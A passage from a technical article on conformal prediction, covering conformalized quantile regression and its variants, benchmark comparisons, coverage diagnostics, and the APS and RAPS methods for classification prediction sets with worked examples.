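The published paper states that CQR "does not suffer from this problem", which is too strong. A quantile model that passes through every training answer has lo = hi, as in the result of Bai and colleagues. The CQR score is then the absolute residual, |y − lo(x)|, and every interval has the same width. CQR's advantage therefore depends on stopping training before the network fits its data too closely. In their experiments, Romano and colleagues choose the number of training passes by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training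 data to test the fit.

### Separate corrections for the two tails

CQR's guarantee limits the total rate of misses but not how they divide between answers below the interval and answers above it. A bank that lends against a house cares mostly about prices below the interval. Romano and colleagues therefore offer a second version (Theorem 2) with a separate threshold for each end. The lower threshold comes from the scores lo(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ and the upper one from Yᵢ − hi(Xᵢ), each at its own miscoverage level, usually α/2. The rank argument applies to each end separately, so on average at most 5% of answers fall below a 90% interval and at most 5% above it, which keeps total coverage at 90% or more. The theorem's wording omits the n+1 correction that its proof requires, so an implementation should use position ⌈(n+1)(1−α/2)⌉ in the sorted scores for both thresholds.

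The stronger guarantee requires more calibration data and usually makes the intervals longer. A finite 90% interval now needs at least 19 calibration examples instead of 9, because each end has to meet a 95% target. Coverage can also exceed the target by up to 2/(n+1), twice as much as before, as *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes. In the experiments of Romano and colleagues, the two-tailed version of CQR with neural networks gave intervals about an eighth longer.

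Separate corrections for the two endpoints can also shorten intervals when the model is biased. Suppose the answers at every input follow the same normal distribution, whose middle 90% lies in [2, 6], but the model predicts both endpoints 1 too high, so the raw interval is [3, 7]. A single threshold has to be about 0.57 to reach 90% coverage, which widens the interval to [2.43, 7.57] and leaves 9.8% of answers below it and 0.2% above. Separate thresholds of 1 for the lower endpoint and −1 for the upper give [2, 6], which is more than a fifth shorter and leaves 5% of answers on each side.

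Cheung, Netherton and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Aware Conformal Prediction for Metric-Based Imaging Pipelines*, proved that a constant bias b can lengthen single-threshold intervals by up to 2|b| but doesn't change the length of two-tailed intervals. They tested this on organ volumes and radiation doses measured from CT scans reconstructed from few X-ray images, with 35 patients for calibration and 5 for testing. For the right lung, where the average bias in volume was 87 cm³, two-tailed intervals were 200 cm³ long and single-threshold intervals were 304 cm³ long. For the heart, where the bias was under 2 cm³, the two-tailed intervals were longer, at 450 cm³ against 303 cm³. The two-tailed lengths are probably somewhat too short, because the reported coverage was between 90% and 93%, while the exact recipe covers at least 94% with 35 calibration patients.

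The permitted misses need not be split equally between the two ends of the interval. Wang (2026), in *Geometry of tail allocation in conformal prediction intervals*, studied outcomes with heavy tails, such as costs that are occasionally enormous, in the limit of small α. If the upper tail reaches eight times as far as the lower one and the tail index, a measure of heaviness, is 0.5, the shortest interval puts 80% of the permitted misses at the upper end. An equal split makes the interval 14% longer. The user must choose the split without looking at the calibration data.

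The Python library MAPIE corrects the two ends of the interval separately unless the user asks for a single correction, so its intervals can differ from those of the four-step algorithm above.

### Choosing the quantile levels

A 90% interval need not start from the 5% and 95% quantiles, because calibration corrects the raw interval whichever levels the network estimates. Levels nearer the median are easier to estimate because more data lie beyond them. Of 1,000 training examples, about 50 lie above the 95% quantile and about 100 above the 90% quantile. Levels nearer the median also help when a model's raw intervals are too wide. Romano and colleagues report this problem for quantile regression forests, which estimate quantiles from an ensemble of decision trees, and occasionally for neural networks.

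They therefore tune the levels, choosing the ones that give the shortest average interval in cross-validation on the training part. Sesia and Candès (2019), in *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, tune the levels until the raw intervals cover about 1 − 2α of held-out training answers, which is 80% for a 90% target. *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems* (2021) describes the adjustment as a "softening" factor w, with levels wα/2 and 1 − wα/2. At α = 0.1, w = 2 gives the 10% and 90% quantiles.

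Tuning on the training part preserves the guarantee because it belongs to fitting lo and hi, but tuning on the calibration scores would invalidate the proof.

### Crossed quantiles and empty intervals

The lower estimate can exceed the upper one, a problem called quantile crossing, because the pinball loss does not enforce their order. Crossing is rare for levels as far apart as 5% and 95%, and more likely for levels close together. If lo = 6 and hi = 5 at some input, the raw interval is empty, and the lowest possible score is 0.5, at the midpoint 5.5. Coverage stays valid on average, because the score is still a fixed function, but the interval at this input is empty whenever the threshold is below 0.5.

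The simplest repair is to swap the two values, as Sesia and Candès do. Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon (2007) support this theoretically in *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing*. They estimate quantiles at many levels, sort the estimates into increasing order, and prove that the sorted curve is closer to the true one than the original. In the example, if the true quantiles are 3 and 7, the crossed estimates are off by 3 and 2, while the swapped estimates are off by only 2 and 1.

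Kivaranovic and colleagues design the network so that its quantile estimates are always in order. The first unit's output is the lower quantile. The median is the larger of the lower quantile and the second unit's output, and the upper quantile is the larger of the median and the third unit's output.

A negative threshold can also empty an interval whose ends are in the right order. With a threshold of −0.3, the raw interval [3, 3.4] would run from 3.3 to 3.1, so it contains nothing. *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* (2026) therefore sets the length of a CQR interval to hi − lo + 2q, or to zero when that number is negative. Empty intervals already count as misses in the guarantee, but they are useless to someone who needs a range. They also occur where the network's range is narrowest, at inputs that would otherwise look the easiest to predict.

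Wang avoids the problem by setting negative corrections to zero, so calibration can widen intervals but never narrow them. The lower bound on coverage still holds because longer intervals cover at least as much, but raw intervals that are too wide stay too wide. Returning the midpoint of the raw interval whenever the corrected one is empty keeps intervals shorter, and it preserves the bound because adding a point to an empty set cannot reduce coverage.

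### One shift for every input

The NeurIPS reviewer also pointed out that Romano and colleagues criticise the plain residual score for giving every interval the length 2q, yet the length of a CQR interval, hi(x) − lo(x) + 2q, contains the same constant term. All of the variation in length comes from the fitted quantiles. Calibration changes every interval's length by the same amount, so it can correct the average level of the quantiles but not their shape.

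Suppose a network predicts the interval [3, 7] for two kinds of input. For 80% of inputs, the distance between the answer and 5 is spread evenly from 0 to 2.22, so the raw interval covers 90% of the answers. The other 20% were scarce in the training data, and the network underestimates their spread. Their distances are spread evenly from 0 to 4, so the raw interval covers only half of their answers. With a large calibration set and a 90% target, the threshold is about 0.2, so every interval becomes [2.8, 7.2]. This covers 99% of the common kind and 55% of the scarce kind. The scarce inputs needed a threshold of 1.6 to reach 90% coverage, while the common ones needed no correction. A separate threshold for each group would fix this if the user knew the groups in advance.

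### Scaled corrections

Two variants let the size of the correction depend on the input. Kivaranovic and colleagues scale it by the distance from the median to each end of the raw interval, a version that Sesia and Candès named CQR-m. Sesia and Candès also added CQR-r, an idea they credit to Yaniv Romano, which scales by the full width of the raw interval and needs no median. In the table, med is the fitted median and q is the usual threshold, computed from each method's own scores.

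| Method | Score of an answer y | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| CQR | max(lo − y, y − hi) | lo − q to hi + q |
| CQR-m | max((lo − y)/(med − lo), (y − hi)/(hi − med)) | lo − q(med − lo) to hi + q(hi − med) |
| CQR-r | max((lo − y)/(hi − lo), (y − hi)/(hi − lo)) | lo − q(hi − lo) to hi + q(hi − lo) |

For a raw interval of [3, 7] with a median of 4, a threshold of 0.1 gives [2.9, 7.3] under CQR-m and [2.6, 7.4] under CQR-r. The rank argument covers both variants, since their score functions are also fixed once training ends. If the quantiles are in order, neither variant returns an empty interval. The lowest CQR-r score is −1/2, at the midpoint of the raw interval, so even the most negative threshold only shrinks the interval to that point. The lowest CQR-m score is −1, at the median, so its interval always contains the median.

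Dividing by a small distance can make a score very large. If the median is 3.01 and the lower end is 3, an answer of 2.9 has a CQR-m score of 10, although it misses by only 0.1. When enough calibration examples have such scores, the threshold and the intervals become huge. Sesia and Candès saw this with random forests on one data set when they kept a tenth of the data or less for calibration. The ordering method of Kivaranovic and colleagues can even make the median equal to one of the ends, so the denominator is zero. CQR-r is less prone to this problem because it divides by the whole width of the interval.

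Scaling helps when the raw interval has the right shape but the wrong coverage level. Suppose half of the inputs have normal noise with standard deviation 1, half have standard deviation 3, and the network estimates the 10% and 90% quantiles perfectly. CQR reaches 90% coverage overall by moving each end outwards by about 0.59, which covers 94% of answers at the low-noise inputs and 86% at the high-noise ones. CQR-r stretches every interval by the same factor and covers 90% at both. Its average length is 6.58, compared with 6.31 for CQR, so a comparison by average length alone would favour CQR despite its less even coverage.

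Scaling does not help the scarce inputs in the earlier example, because both kinds of input have the raw interval [3, 7]. Rossellini, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Integrating Uncertainty Awareness into Conformalized Quantile Regression*, explain this by separating two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread of the answers, which the width of the raw interval already reflects. Epistemic uncertainty is the error in the estimated quantiles, which more data would reduce. In a medical study, a group with few patients can have both a narrow range of outcomes and poorly estimated quantiles. CQR-r would give such a group a small correction when it needs a large one.

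The variant UACQR-S scales the correction at each end of the interval by an estimate of how uncertain that fitted quantile is. This estimate can come from refitting the quantiles on random subsamples of the training data and measuring how much they vary at each input. A second variant, UACQR-P, sorts the refitted estimates at each input and uses calibration to choose which percentile of them to use as the ends. Random forests already contain many separately fitted trees, and neural networks pass through many intermediate versions during training, so neither variant requires extra training for these models. Both keep the marginal guarantee. How much they improve coverage at individual inputs depends on how well the variation between refits tracks the actual error, and it will miss any error that all the refits share.

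The choice among CQR, CQR-m and CQR-r matters little with enough data, because all three converge to the interval between the true quantiles. Sesia and Candès prove this convergence assuming that the examples are independent draws, the fitted quantiles converge to the true ones, and the scores have positive density around zero. Their result allows the noise to differ between inputs, unlike the earlier result of Lei and colleagues for the plain residual.

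*Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Efficiency in Conformalized Regression* (2025) bounds how fast the length of CQR intervals approaches the ideal one. With N training and n calibration examples, the expected gap is at most of the order of

1/√N + 1/(α²N) + 1/√n + exp(−α²n).

Lowering α from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the second term by 100. The last term is negligible at α = 0.1 with 1,000 calibration examples, but at α = 0.01 it is still 0.37 with 10,000. Keeping the intervals close to their ideal length may therefore require far more data at very high coverage targets, even though 99 calibration examples are enough for a valid finite interval at α = 0.01.

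## How CQR performs on data

CQR's coverage guarantee holds for any quantile model, so experiments mainly show how long its intervals are and how evenly they cover different inputs. In experiments from 2019, CQR gave much shorter intervals than methods based on residuals. Later benchmarks include other methods that outperform CQR when the response variable is skewed, and in one benchmark scaled residuals give more even coverage than CQR.

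### The 2019 experiments

Romano and colleagues tested CQR on eleven public data sets, including bike rentals, concrete strength, crime rates, blog and Facebook comments, and medical spending. They randomly split each one 20 times into 80% training and 20% test data, and used half of the training data for fitting and half for calibration. They divided the responses in each data set by their mean absolute value to put the interval lengths on a similar scale. The target coverage was 90%.

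| Method | Average length | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Plain residuals, network | 2.16 | 89.92% |
| Plain residuals, random forest | 2.24 | 89.99% |
| Residuals scaled by a learned spread, network | 1.81 | 89.95% |
| Residuals scaled by a learned spread, random forest | 1.82 | 89.95% |
| CQR, network | 1.40 | 90.05% |
| CQR, random forest | 1.41 | 90.33% |
| Uncalibrated quantile network | 1.49 | 88.51% |
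| Uncalibrated quantile forest | 2.23 | 92.62% |

With neural networks, CQR intervals were 35% shorter than those from plain residuals and 23% shorter than those from scaled residuals. CQR beat both approaches on ten of the eleven data sets.

The uncalibrated models needed no calibration set, so they had twice as much data for fitting, yet their intervals were longer than CQR's. Part of the forest's improvement comes from tuning, because CQR chose the forest's quantile levels by cross-validation while the uncalibrated forest used 5% and 95%. The network's shortfall of 1.5 points is an average over many data sets, so the shortfall on some of them may be larger. Romano and colleagues cite other work in which quantile networks with a 95% target covered anywhere from 95% to well below 50%, depending on training settings.

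The average lengths depend heavily on a few sources. Three of the eleven data sets are successive panels of one medical spending survey, and two are variants of the same Facebook data. The three medical panels account for about half of the total width in the CQR results that Sesia and Candès later published for the same data sets. The comparison therefore mainly reflects performance on data like medical spending, where most people spend little and a few spend a great deal.

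Correcting the two ends of the interval separately raised the average length from 1.40 to 1.58 for networks and from 1.41 to 1.57 for forests. Skewness probably explains much of this increase. Suppose the answers at some input follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, which has a long upper tail and no values below zero. An interval from 0 to 2.30 covers 90% of them, and the other 10% all lie above it. If only 5% may lie above, the upper end must extend to 3.00. Leaving out the lowest 5% shortens the interval only slightly, because those answers are packed into a short range near zero.

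CQR with random forests covered more than 90% on both Facebook data sets because many calibration scores were equal. The responses are comment counts, and a quantile forest usually returns values it saw in training, so the scores fall on a few repeated values. If 80% of scores are negative, 15% are exactly zero and 5% are positive, the threshold is zero and coverage is 95%, while the next lower threshold would give only 80%. Neural networks rarely produce such ties because their quantile estimates vary continuously.

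### Why scaled residuals lost ground

The scaled method learns its local error estimate, σ(x), from training errors. When a network fits its training data almost perfectly, those errors are a poor guide to which inputs are hard to predict.

In practice, the method divides each residual by σ(x) plus a constant, to avoid dividing by a number near zero. Romano and colleagues set the constant to 1 and found this considerably better than 0. But 1 is also the average absolute value of the response after their rescaling, so the constant can be much larger than σ(x). Suppose the network's typical error is 0.02 on easy training inputs and 0.06 on hard ones, but 0.2 and 0.6 on new data. If σ(x) matches the training errors, the divisors are 1.02 and 1.06, so the intervals for hard inputs are only 4% longer, although the errors on new hard inputs are three times as large.

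The networks stopped training early to limit overfitting, and scaling still shortened the average interval from 2.16 to 1.81, so the loss of adaptiveness was only partial. A second weakness is that scaled intervals tend to be longer than plain ones when the noise is the same at every input, probably because estimating σ(x) adds variation.

### CQR against CQR-m and CQR-r

Sesia and Candès compared CQR with the two variants that scale the correction, using the same eleven data sets and a twelfth of house prices in King County, Washington. They tried random forests and neural networks, varied the share of data used for training from 10% to 98%, and repeated each experiment ten times. CQR had the shortest average interval on all twelve data sets.

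| Data set | CQR | CQR-r | CQR-m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog comments | 1.269 | 1.462 | 1.351 |
| Protein structure | 0.995 | 1.048 | 1.114 |
| Crime rates | 1.461 | 1.548 | 1.617 |
| Medical spending, panel 19 | 2.300 | 2.349 | 2.442 |
| School test scores | 0.179 | 0.180 | 0.181 |

Across the twelve data sets, each variant's intervals were about 5% longer on average. Many of the gaps are smaller than the variation between repeats, which was 0.16 for CQR on the medical panel above, so the consistency across data sets is better evidence than any single gap.

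The comparison covers only interval length and marginal coverage. CQR-r's intervals can be longer than CQR's because they cover noisy inputs better, so these results do not show which method's coverage is more even across inputs.

The published figures also somewhat overstate performance, because they show each method with its best model and training share. On the concrete data, CQR's coverage averaged 87.5%, with a standard deviation of 6.1 points. A spread that large suggests the best setting left only a few dozen examples for calibration. With so few, choosing the setting with the shortest intervals favours those where the threshold happened to be low.

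Sesia and Candès recommend using 70% to 90% of the data for training. Training on less makes the quantile estimates too poor for the intervals to adapt to the input, and training on more makes coverage vary too much from one calibration set to another.

Their theorem that all three methods converge to the interval between the true quantiles assumes, among other things, that the scores have positive density around zero. Count data can violate this because tied scores have no density. The interval between the true quantiles leaves equal shares of answers above and below it, and is not always the shortest one.

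### Skewed and multi-peaked answers

For the exponential distribution above, the interval between the 5% and 95% quantiles runs from 0.05 to 3.00. It is 28% longer than the interval from 0 to 2.30, which has the same coverage. More data cannot remove the extra length, because a better quantile model only brings CQR's interval closer to the longer one.

CQR does even worse when the answer has two likely ranges. If half of the answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the other half between 9 and 10, the interval from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile has length 9.8. Two separate ranges with a total length of 1.8 would also cover 90% of the answers.

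Guo, Luo and Zhou (2026), in *Fast Conformal Prediction using Conditional Interquantile Intervals*, compared methods including CQR and conformal histogram regression (CHR; Sesia and Romano, 2021) on simulated data with different amounts of skewness. CHR estimates a histogram of the answers at each input and looks for the shortest interval with enough probability. CQR's intervals were 6% longer than CHR's at a skewness of 0.66, 14% longer at 1.71 and 58% longer at 2.70. At the highest skewness, raising the total sample from 500 to 5,000 shortened CHR's intervals from 3.67 to 3.39 but lengthened CQR's from 5.17 to 5.35.

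Guo and colleagues also proposed a faster method, conformal interquantile regression (CIR). A network estimates about 100 evenly spaced quantiles, which divide the possible answers into pieces of equal estimated probability, so pieces are shorter where answers are concentrated. For each calibration example, the method starts from the shortest piece and repeatedly adds the shorter of the two neighbouring pieces until it reaches the true answer. The score is the number of pieces used. Calibration on these scores sets the number of pieces in every new interval. Each new prediction is a single interval that can extend further towards the side where answers are dense.

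In *Conformal Thresholded Intervals for Efficient Regression*, Luo and Zhou (2025) use the same pieces, but score an answer by the length of the piece that contains it. Their method, conformal thresholded intervals (CTI), keeps every piece shorter than the threshold, so the set can consist of several separate ranges. This suits answers whose distribution has several peaks. Luo and Zhou report that CTI gives smaller sets than earlier methods, but Guo and colleagues object that the sets are often highly fragmented.

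CTI also saves length by covering uncertain inputs less often, because it applies the same length limit to every input. Suppose the noise is normal, with standard deviation 1 for half of the inputs and 3 for the other half. With perfect quantile estimates and very fine pieces, CTI covers 96% of answers at the low-noise inputs and 84% at the high-noise ones. Its average length is 6.27, against 6.58 for intervals that cover 90% at both. A user who compares methods by marginal coverage and average length would choose CTI here, even though it reduces length by less than 5%.

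### Length and conditional coverage on the 2019 data

Guo and colleagues repeated part of the 2019 experiments with the newer methods, on seven of the eleven data sets. They used 2,000 examples for training, 2,000 for calibration and the same quantile network for every method. Besides interval length, they measured worst-slab coverage, the lowest coverage among all sufficiently large slices of the inputs between two parallel planes.

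| Data set | Length: CQR | Length: CHR | Length: CIR | Worst slab: CQR | Worst slab: CHR | Worst slab: CIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | 14.5 | 13.1 | 12.7 | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Blog comments | 15.2 | 11.1 | 13.1 | 87% | 88% | 90% |
| Facebook 1 | 14.6 | 10.6 | 12.9 | 89% | 87% | 90% |
| Facebook 2 | 14.2 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 89% | 87% | 90% |
| Medical spending 19 | 29.0 | 20.3 | 21.2 | 89% | 90% | 90% |
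| Medical spending 20 | 28.1 | 19.2 | 20.2 | 89% | 90% | 90% |
| Medical spending 21 | 30.3 | 20.4 | 21.5 | 89% | 90% | 90% |

CHR and CIR both produce shorter intervals than CQR on every data set, by about 30% on medical spending and 10% to 12% on protein structure. The three methods have similar conditional coverage, differing by at most three points. CHR's shorter intervals on the Facebook data come with slightly worse coverage in the worst slab. CHR is also several hundred times slower than CIR at calibration and prediction, and CQR is faster than both.

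Estimating the whole distribution does not guarantee short intervals. Distributional conformal prediction, which calibrates the estimated percentile of the answer, produced intervals with an average length of 1,422 on the blog data, more than 90 times CQR's. On the protein structure data, its intervals averaged 14.6, almost the same as CQR's.

### A benchmark on other data

Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, tested thirteen methods on six further data sets with one numerical output, including house prices and computer activity. They used 60% of the data for training, 10% for calibration and 30% for testing, and averaged the results over ten runs. One of the methods, designed for several outputs, reduces to CQR when there is only one.

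They estimated the average absolute difference between coverage at each input and 90%. The estimate comes from a classifier that predicts from the input whether the interval will contain the answer. If coverage is 90% at every input, no classifier can do better than always predicting 90%. An imperfect classifier misses some of the variation in coverage, so the estimate tends to be too low. The results for five of the methods, averaged over the six data sets, are as follows.

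| Method | Average length | Estimated deviation from 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Plain residuals | 1.24 | 7.2 points |
| CQR | 1.21 | 5.4 points |
| Residuals scaled by an estimated spread | 1.22 | 2.8 points |
| Cutoff on an estimated density (DR-CP) | 1.11 | 4.4 points |
| Samples from an estimated distribution (C-PCP) | 1.59 | 3.7 points |

CQR does not show the large length advantage here that it had in 2019. Its intervals are about as long as those from plain or scaled residuals, and its coverage is less even than that of scaled residuals on all six data sets, though only slightly on one. DR-CP, which includes every value whose estimated density exceeds a single calibrated cutoff, gives shorter prediction sets and more even coverage than CQR on average. C-PCP's coverage is fairly even, but its intervals are about 30% longer than CQR's.

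The difference from 2019 probably reflects both the data and the competing methods. The six data sets include nothing like the comment counts and medical bills that dominated the earlier average, and modern estimates of the spread may be better than those from a second network fitted to training errors. Six data sets are too few to establish a general ranking, and Bao, Colombo and colleagues (2025) note in *A Review and Comparative Analysis of Univariate Conformal Regression Methods* that few studies compare these methods in a unified way. Still, the results are enough to justify running scaled residuals as a baseline alongside CQR.

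### Small data sets and poorly fitted quantiles

A small data set hurts CQR in two ways. A small calibration set makes the coverage of any split conformal method unpredictable. The outer quantiles are also hard to estimate, because they depend mostly on a few extreme responses, while a model of the average response uses them all. On the school data, with 2,161 examples, the interval lengths of the three CQR variants differed by about 1%, so the choice of correction hardly mattered.

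Calibration adjusts every interval by the same amount, so it cannot repair quantiles that fit poorly for only some inputs. *Conformalized Percentile Interval*, a 2026 paper on a newer method, divides the test points of each data set into four groups along the main direction of variation in the features. On one data set, about computers, all five methods it compares covered too few answers in the same group, so changing the method did not help.

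### Checking a fitted CQR model

The checks below need a test set that played no part in training or calibration.

The size of the threshold shows how much CQR corrects the quantile model's intervals. If the raw intervals range from 1 to 4 in length and the threshold is 0.1, the final lengths range from 1.2 to 4.2, and most of each length comes from the quantile model. With a threshold of 5, they range from 11 to 14, which is close to a constant width. A threshold that is large relative to the raw lengths means that the quantile model needs more data, less overfitting or different quantile levels. A user should also count the crossed quantiles, the empty intervals and the calibration scores exactly equal to the threshold, since many such ties lead to overcoverage.

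Counting the misses on each side of the interval reveals skewness or bias. Among 1,000 test examples with 90% coverage, a balanced interval misses about 50 answers on each side. If 90 answers lie above the interval and 10 below, the user can correct the two ends separately when misses above do more harm, or try CHR or CIR to get a shorter interval. A histogram of answers at similar inputs shows whether they have several peaks, in which case any single interval may be longer than necessary.

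The size of the misses matters too. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (2026) argues that coverage and length alone are inadequate measures, and discusses two others, excess and deficit, which Navratil and colleagues proposed in 2020. Deficit is how far missed answers lie outside the interval, and excess is how far covered answers lie inside it. For CQR, both are easy to compute by applying the score to the final interval. Positive scores are deficits, and the absolute values of negative scores are excesses.

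Coverage should then be computed within groups, such as quarters of the test set ordered by interval length or by an important feature. With a 90% target and 250 examples in each quarter, the observed coverage has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so 88% is within normal sampling variation but 80% is too low to be explained by it.

Braun and colleagues provide an open-source package, `covmetrics`, with their classifier test, which can find coverage failures that no one thought to look for. They recommend LightGBM, a fast method based on decision trees, and cross-validation, so that the classifier makes predictions only for examples it wasn't trained on. Suppose the classifier predicts coverage below 90% for 200 of 1,000 test examples, and the intervals contain the true answer for 160 of those 200 and 740 of the other 800. Coverage is then 80% in the first group and 92.5% in the second.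 The estimated deviation is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 4 points, although overall coverage is exactly 90%.

This classifier test is more reliable than worst-slab coverage when there are many features. In a simulation with eight features and 1,500 test points, Braun and colleagues measured worst-slab coverage of 74% for intervals with uneven coverage and 79% for intervals with exactly 90% coverage at every input. The second figure is also below 90% because the search picks out whichever slab happened to have the most misses. The classifier test gave a deviation of 9.1 points for the uneven intervals, where the true value was 9.8, and approximately zero for the others.

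## From class probabilities to regularized adaptive prediction sets

CQR moves the ends of an interval, so it works only when the answers are numbers. Class labels such as "fox squirrel" and "marmot" have no natural order, so a classification method has to get one from the classifier. Most neural classifiers end in a softmax, a function that turns the network's raw outputs into estimated label probabilities, which are positive and add up to 1. Regularized adaptive prediction sets (RAPS) rank the labels by these probabilities and use calibration to decide how far down the ranking each set should go.

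### The naive rule

Suppose a classifier gives an image's five possible labels the probabilities 0.55, 0.20, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.05. For a 90% target, the obvious rule is to add labels from the most probable downwards until they total at least 0.9. The running totals are 0.55, 0.75, 0.87 and 0.95, so the set contains the first four labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020) call this strategy "naive" in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers Using Conformal Prediction*.

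The naive rule reaches its target coverage only if the probabilities are right, and neural networks' probabilities usually are not. If a classifier gives its top label a probability of 0.95 on images where that label is correct 85% of the time, the naive set contains only that label and includes the correct one 85% of the time. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Angelopoulos and colleagues found that naive sets had slightly too little coverage and were also large. Calibration corrects the coverage, and the choice of score then determines how large the sets are and which inputs they cover.

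### LAC: one cutoff for every input

Write π(y) for the estimated probability of label y at the input x. The simplest score is

s(x, y) = 1 − π(y).

With a threshold q, the set contains every label whose probability is at least 1 − q. This is the least ambiguous set-valued classifier (LAC), which Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016) introduced in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*. Their measure of ambiguity is the average number of labels in a set. They proved that no other rule with the same marginal coverage has a smaller average set size, provided that the probabilities are correct and the share of true labels with a probability exactly at the cutoff is zero.

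Adding a label to an input's prediction set makes the set one label larger and raises coverage in proportion to that label's probability. To reach 90% coverage with the fewest labels, we therefore add the most probable labels first, across all inputs together, and stop at 90%. This is the same as applying a single probability cutoff to every input.

A single cutoff can keep the average prediction set small by undercovering hard inputs. Suppose 80% of images are easy, with a probability of 0.98 on the top label, and 20% are hard, with probabilities of 0.35, 0.25, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.08, and that all these probabilities are correct. At a 90% target, LAC keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.25, so it includes one label for an easy image and two for a hard one. The average set size is 1.2, and overall coverage is 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 90.4%, but coverage is 98% on easy images and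 60% on hard ones.

### APS: a total for each input

Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, criticised the single cutoff for this reason and proposed adaptive prediction sets (APS). Their method keeps the idea of the naive rule, adding labels until they reach a total, but calibrates the total. Let ρ(y) be the combined probability of all labels ranked above y, and let u be a random number drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The APS score is

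s(x, y) = ρ(y) + u·π(y).

With u = 1, this is the running total up to and including y.

When the probabilities are correct, the score of the true label is spread evenly between 0 and 1 at every input, easy or hard. To see why, picture a line from 0 to 1 divided into segments, one for each label in order of rank, with lengths equal to the probabilities. The true label falls on each segment with probability equal to its length, and u picks a uniformly random point within that segment. With a large calibration set, the threshold is close to 0.9, so the sets contain the true label about 90% of the time at every input. Romano and colleagues note that these are the smallest randomized sets with conditional coverage. In the example above, they contain 1.5 labels on average, a quarter more than the LAC sets, because hard images now get three or four labels.

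This argument assumes correct probabilities, so it does not contradict the impossibility result for conditional coverage. When the probabilities are wrong, calibration adjusts how much estimated probability each set must hold. If sets must hold 93% of the estimated probability to cover 90% of the calibration answers, the threshold is 0.93. Marginal coverage still holds, but coverage at individual inputs depends on how the errors in the probabilities are distributed.

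### Why APS sets grow large

Suppose a classifier with 1,000 labels gives the top label 0.60, the next ten labels 0.25 between them, and the other 989 labels the remaining 0.15, or about 0.00015 each. The prediction set then contains about 340 labels at a threshold of 0.90 and about 540 at a threshold of 0.93.

Those hundreds of labels would be worth including for conditional coverage if the small probabilities were reliable. But a network's estimates are too noisy to separate a probability of 0.0001 from one of 0.0002, so the order of the unlikely labels is mostly random. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this the "permutation problem". When a calibration example's true label is among these unlikely labels, the labels ranked above it hold nearly all of the probability, so its score is close to 1. If 5% of the true labels rank that low, a 95% coverage target puts the threshold close to 1 too,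 and every input whose probability is spread over many labels gets a huge set.

When there are few labels, there is no long tail of unlikely ones to enlarge the prediction sets. *Conformal Prediction* (Maneriker, Vadlamani and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark on classifying the nodes of networks, used mostly data sets with 7 to 70 classes. It found the advantage of RAPS over APS much less evident on its data sets than in the general literature, and on one data set with seven classes RAPS did not beat randomized APS.

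### The RAPS score

RAPS adds a penalty for labels far down the ranking:

s(x, y) = ρ(y) + u·π(y) + λ·(o(y) − k_reg)⁺.

- ρ(y) is the combined probability of the labels ranked above y, as in APS.
- u·π(y) is a random share of the label's own probability, with u between 0 and 1.
- o(y) is the label's rank, with 1 for the most probable label, and k_reg is the number of top-ranked labels that escape the penalty.
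- λ is the penalty for each rank beyond k_reg. The sign ⁺ turns negative values into zero, so labels ranked at or above k_reg pay nothing.

Setting λ = 0 gives APS. With λ = 0.1 and k_reg = 2, the penalty is 0.1 for the third label, 0.2 for the fourth and 9.8 for the hundredth. The first two terms sum to at most 1, so the penalty largely determines the score of any label deep in the ranking. It no longer matters whether chance puts a true label at rank 100 or rank 300, because both scores are above any reasonable threshold and the example counts as a miss.

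These misses use up part of the permitted 10%, so the sets have to cover more of the examples whose true label ranks near the top. Calibration does this by raising the threshold. The exchange reduces the average set size when adding a second or third label for an ordinary image recovers more coverage than adding a two-hundredth label for a difficult one.

### Calibration and prediction

1. Fix λ and k_reg using data outside the calibration set.
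2. For each calibration example, sort the labels by probability, find the rank of the true label, draw a fresh u, and compute the true label's score.
3. Take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest of the n scores as the threshold q.
4. For a new input, draw one u, compute the score of every label with it, and return the labels with scores of at most q. Scores rise with rank, so the computation can stop at the first label above q.

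Every example gets its own u in the same way, so the rank argument still applies.

The published pseudocode for step 3 uses the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉th largest score, but the proof in the same paper correctly uses the smallest. With 1,000 calibration examples and α = 0.1, the 901st largest score is the 100th smallest, so following the pseudocode would give coverage of about 10% instead of 90%. The APS pseudocode of Romano and colleagues has the same wording.

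The other slip is in the RAPS prediction pseudocode, which swaps the probabilities of keeping and dropping the label at the boundary. In the five-label example with λ = 0 and a threshold of 0.90, the first three labels total 0.87 and the fourth brings the total to 0.95. The score formula keeps the fourth label when 0.87 + 0.08u ≤ 0.90, which has probability 0.375, but the pseudocode keeps it with probability 0.625. Applying the score formula directly avoids both problems.

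### A worked example

Take the same five probabilities with λ = 0.1, k_reg = 2 and u = 1.

| Rank | Probability | APS score | Penalty | RAPS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.1 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.3 | 1.30 |

At a threshold of 0.96, RAPS returns two labels and APS returns four.

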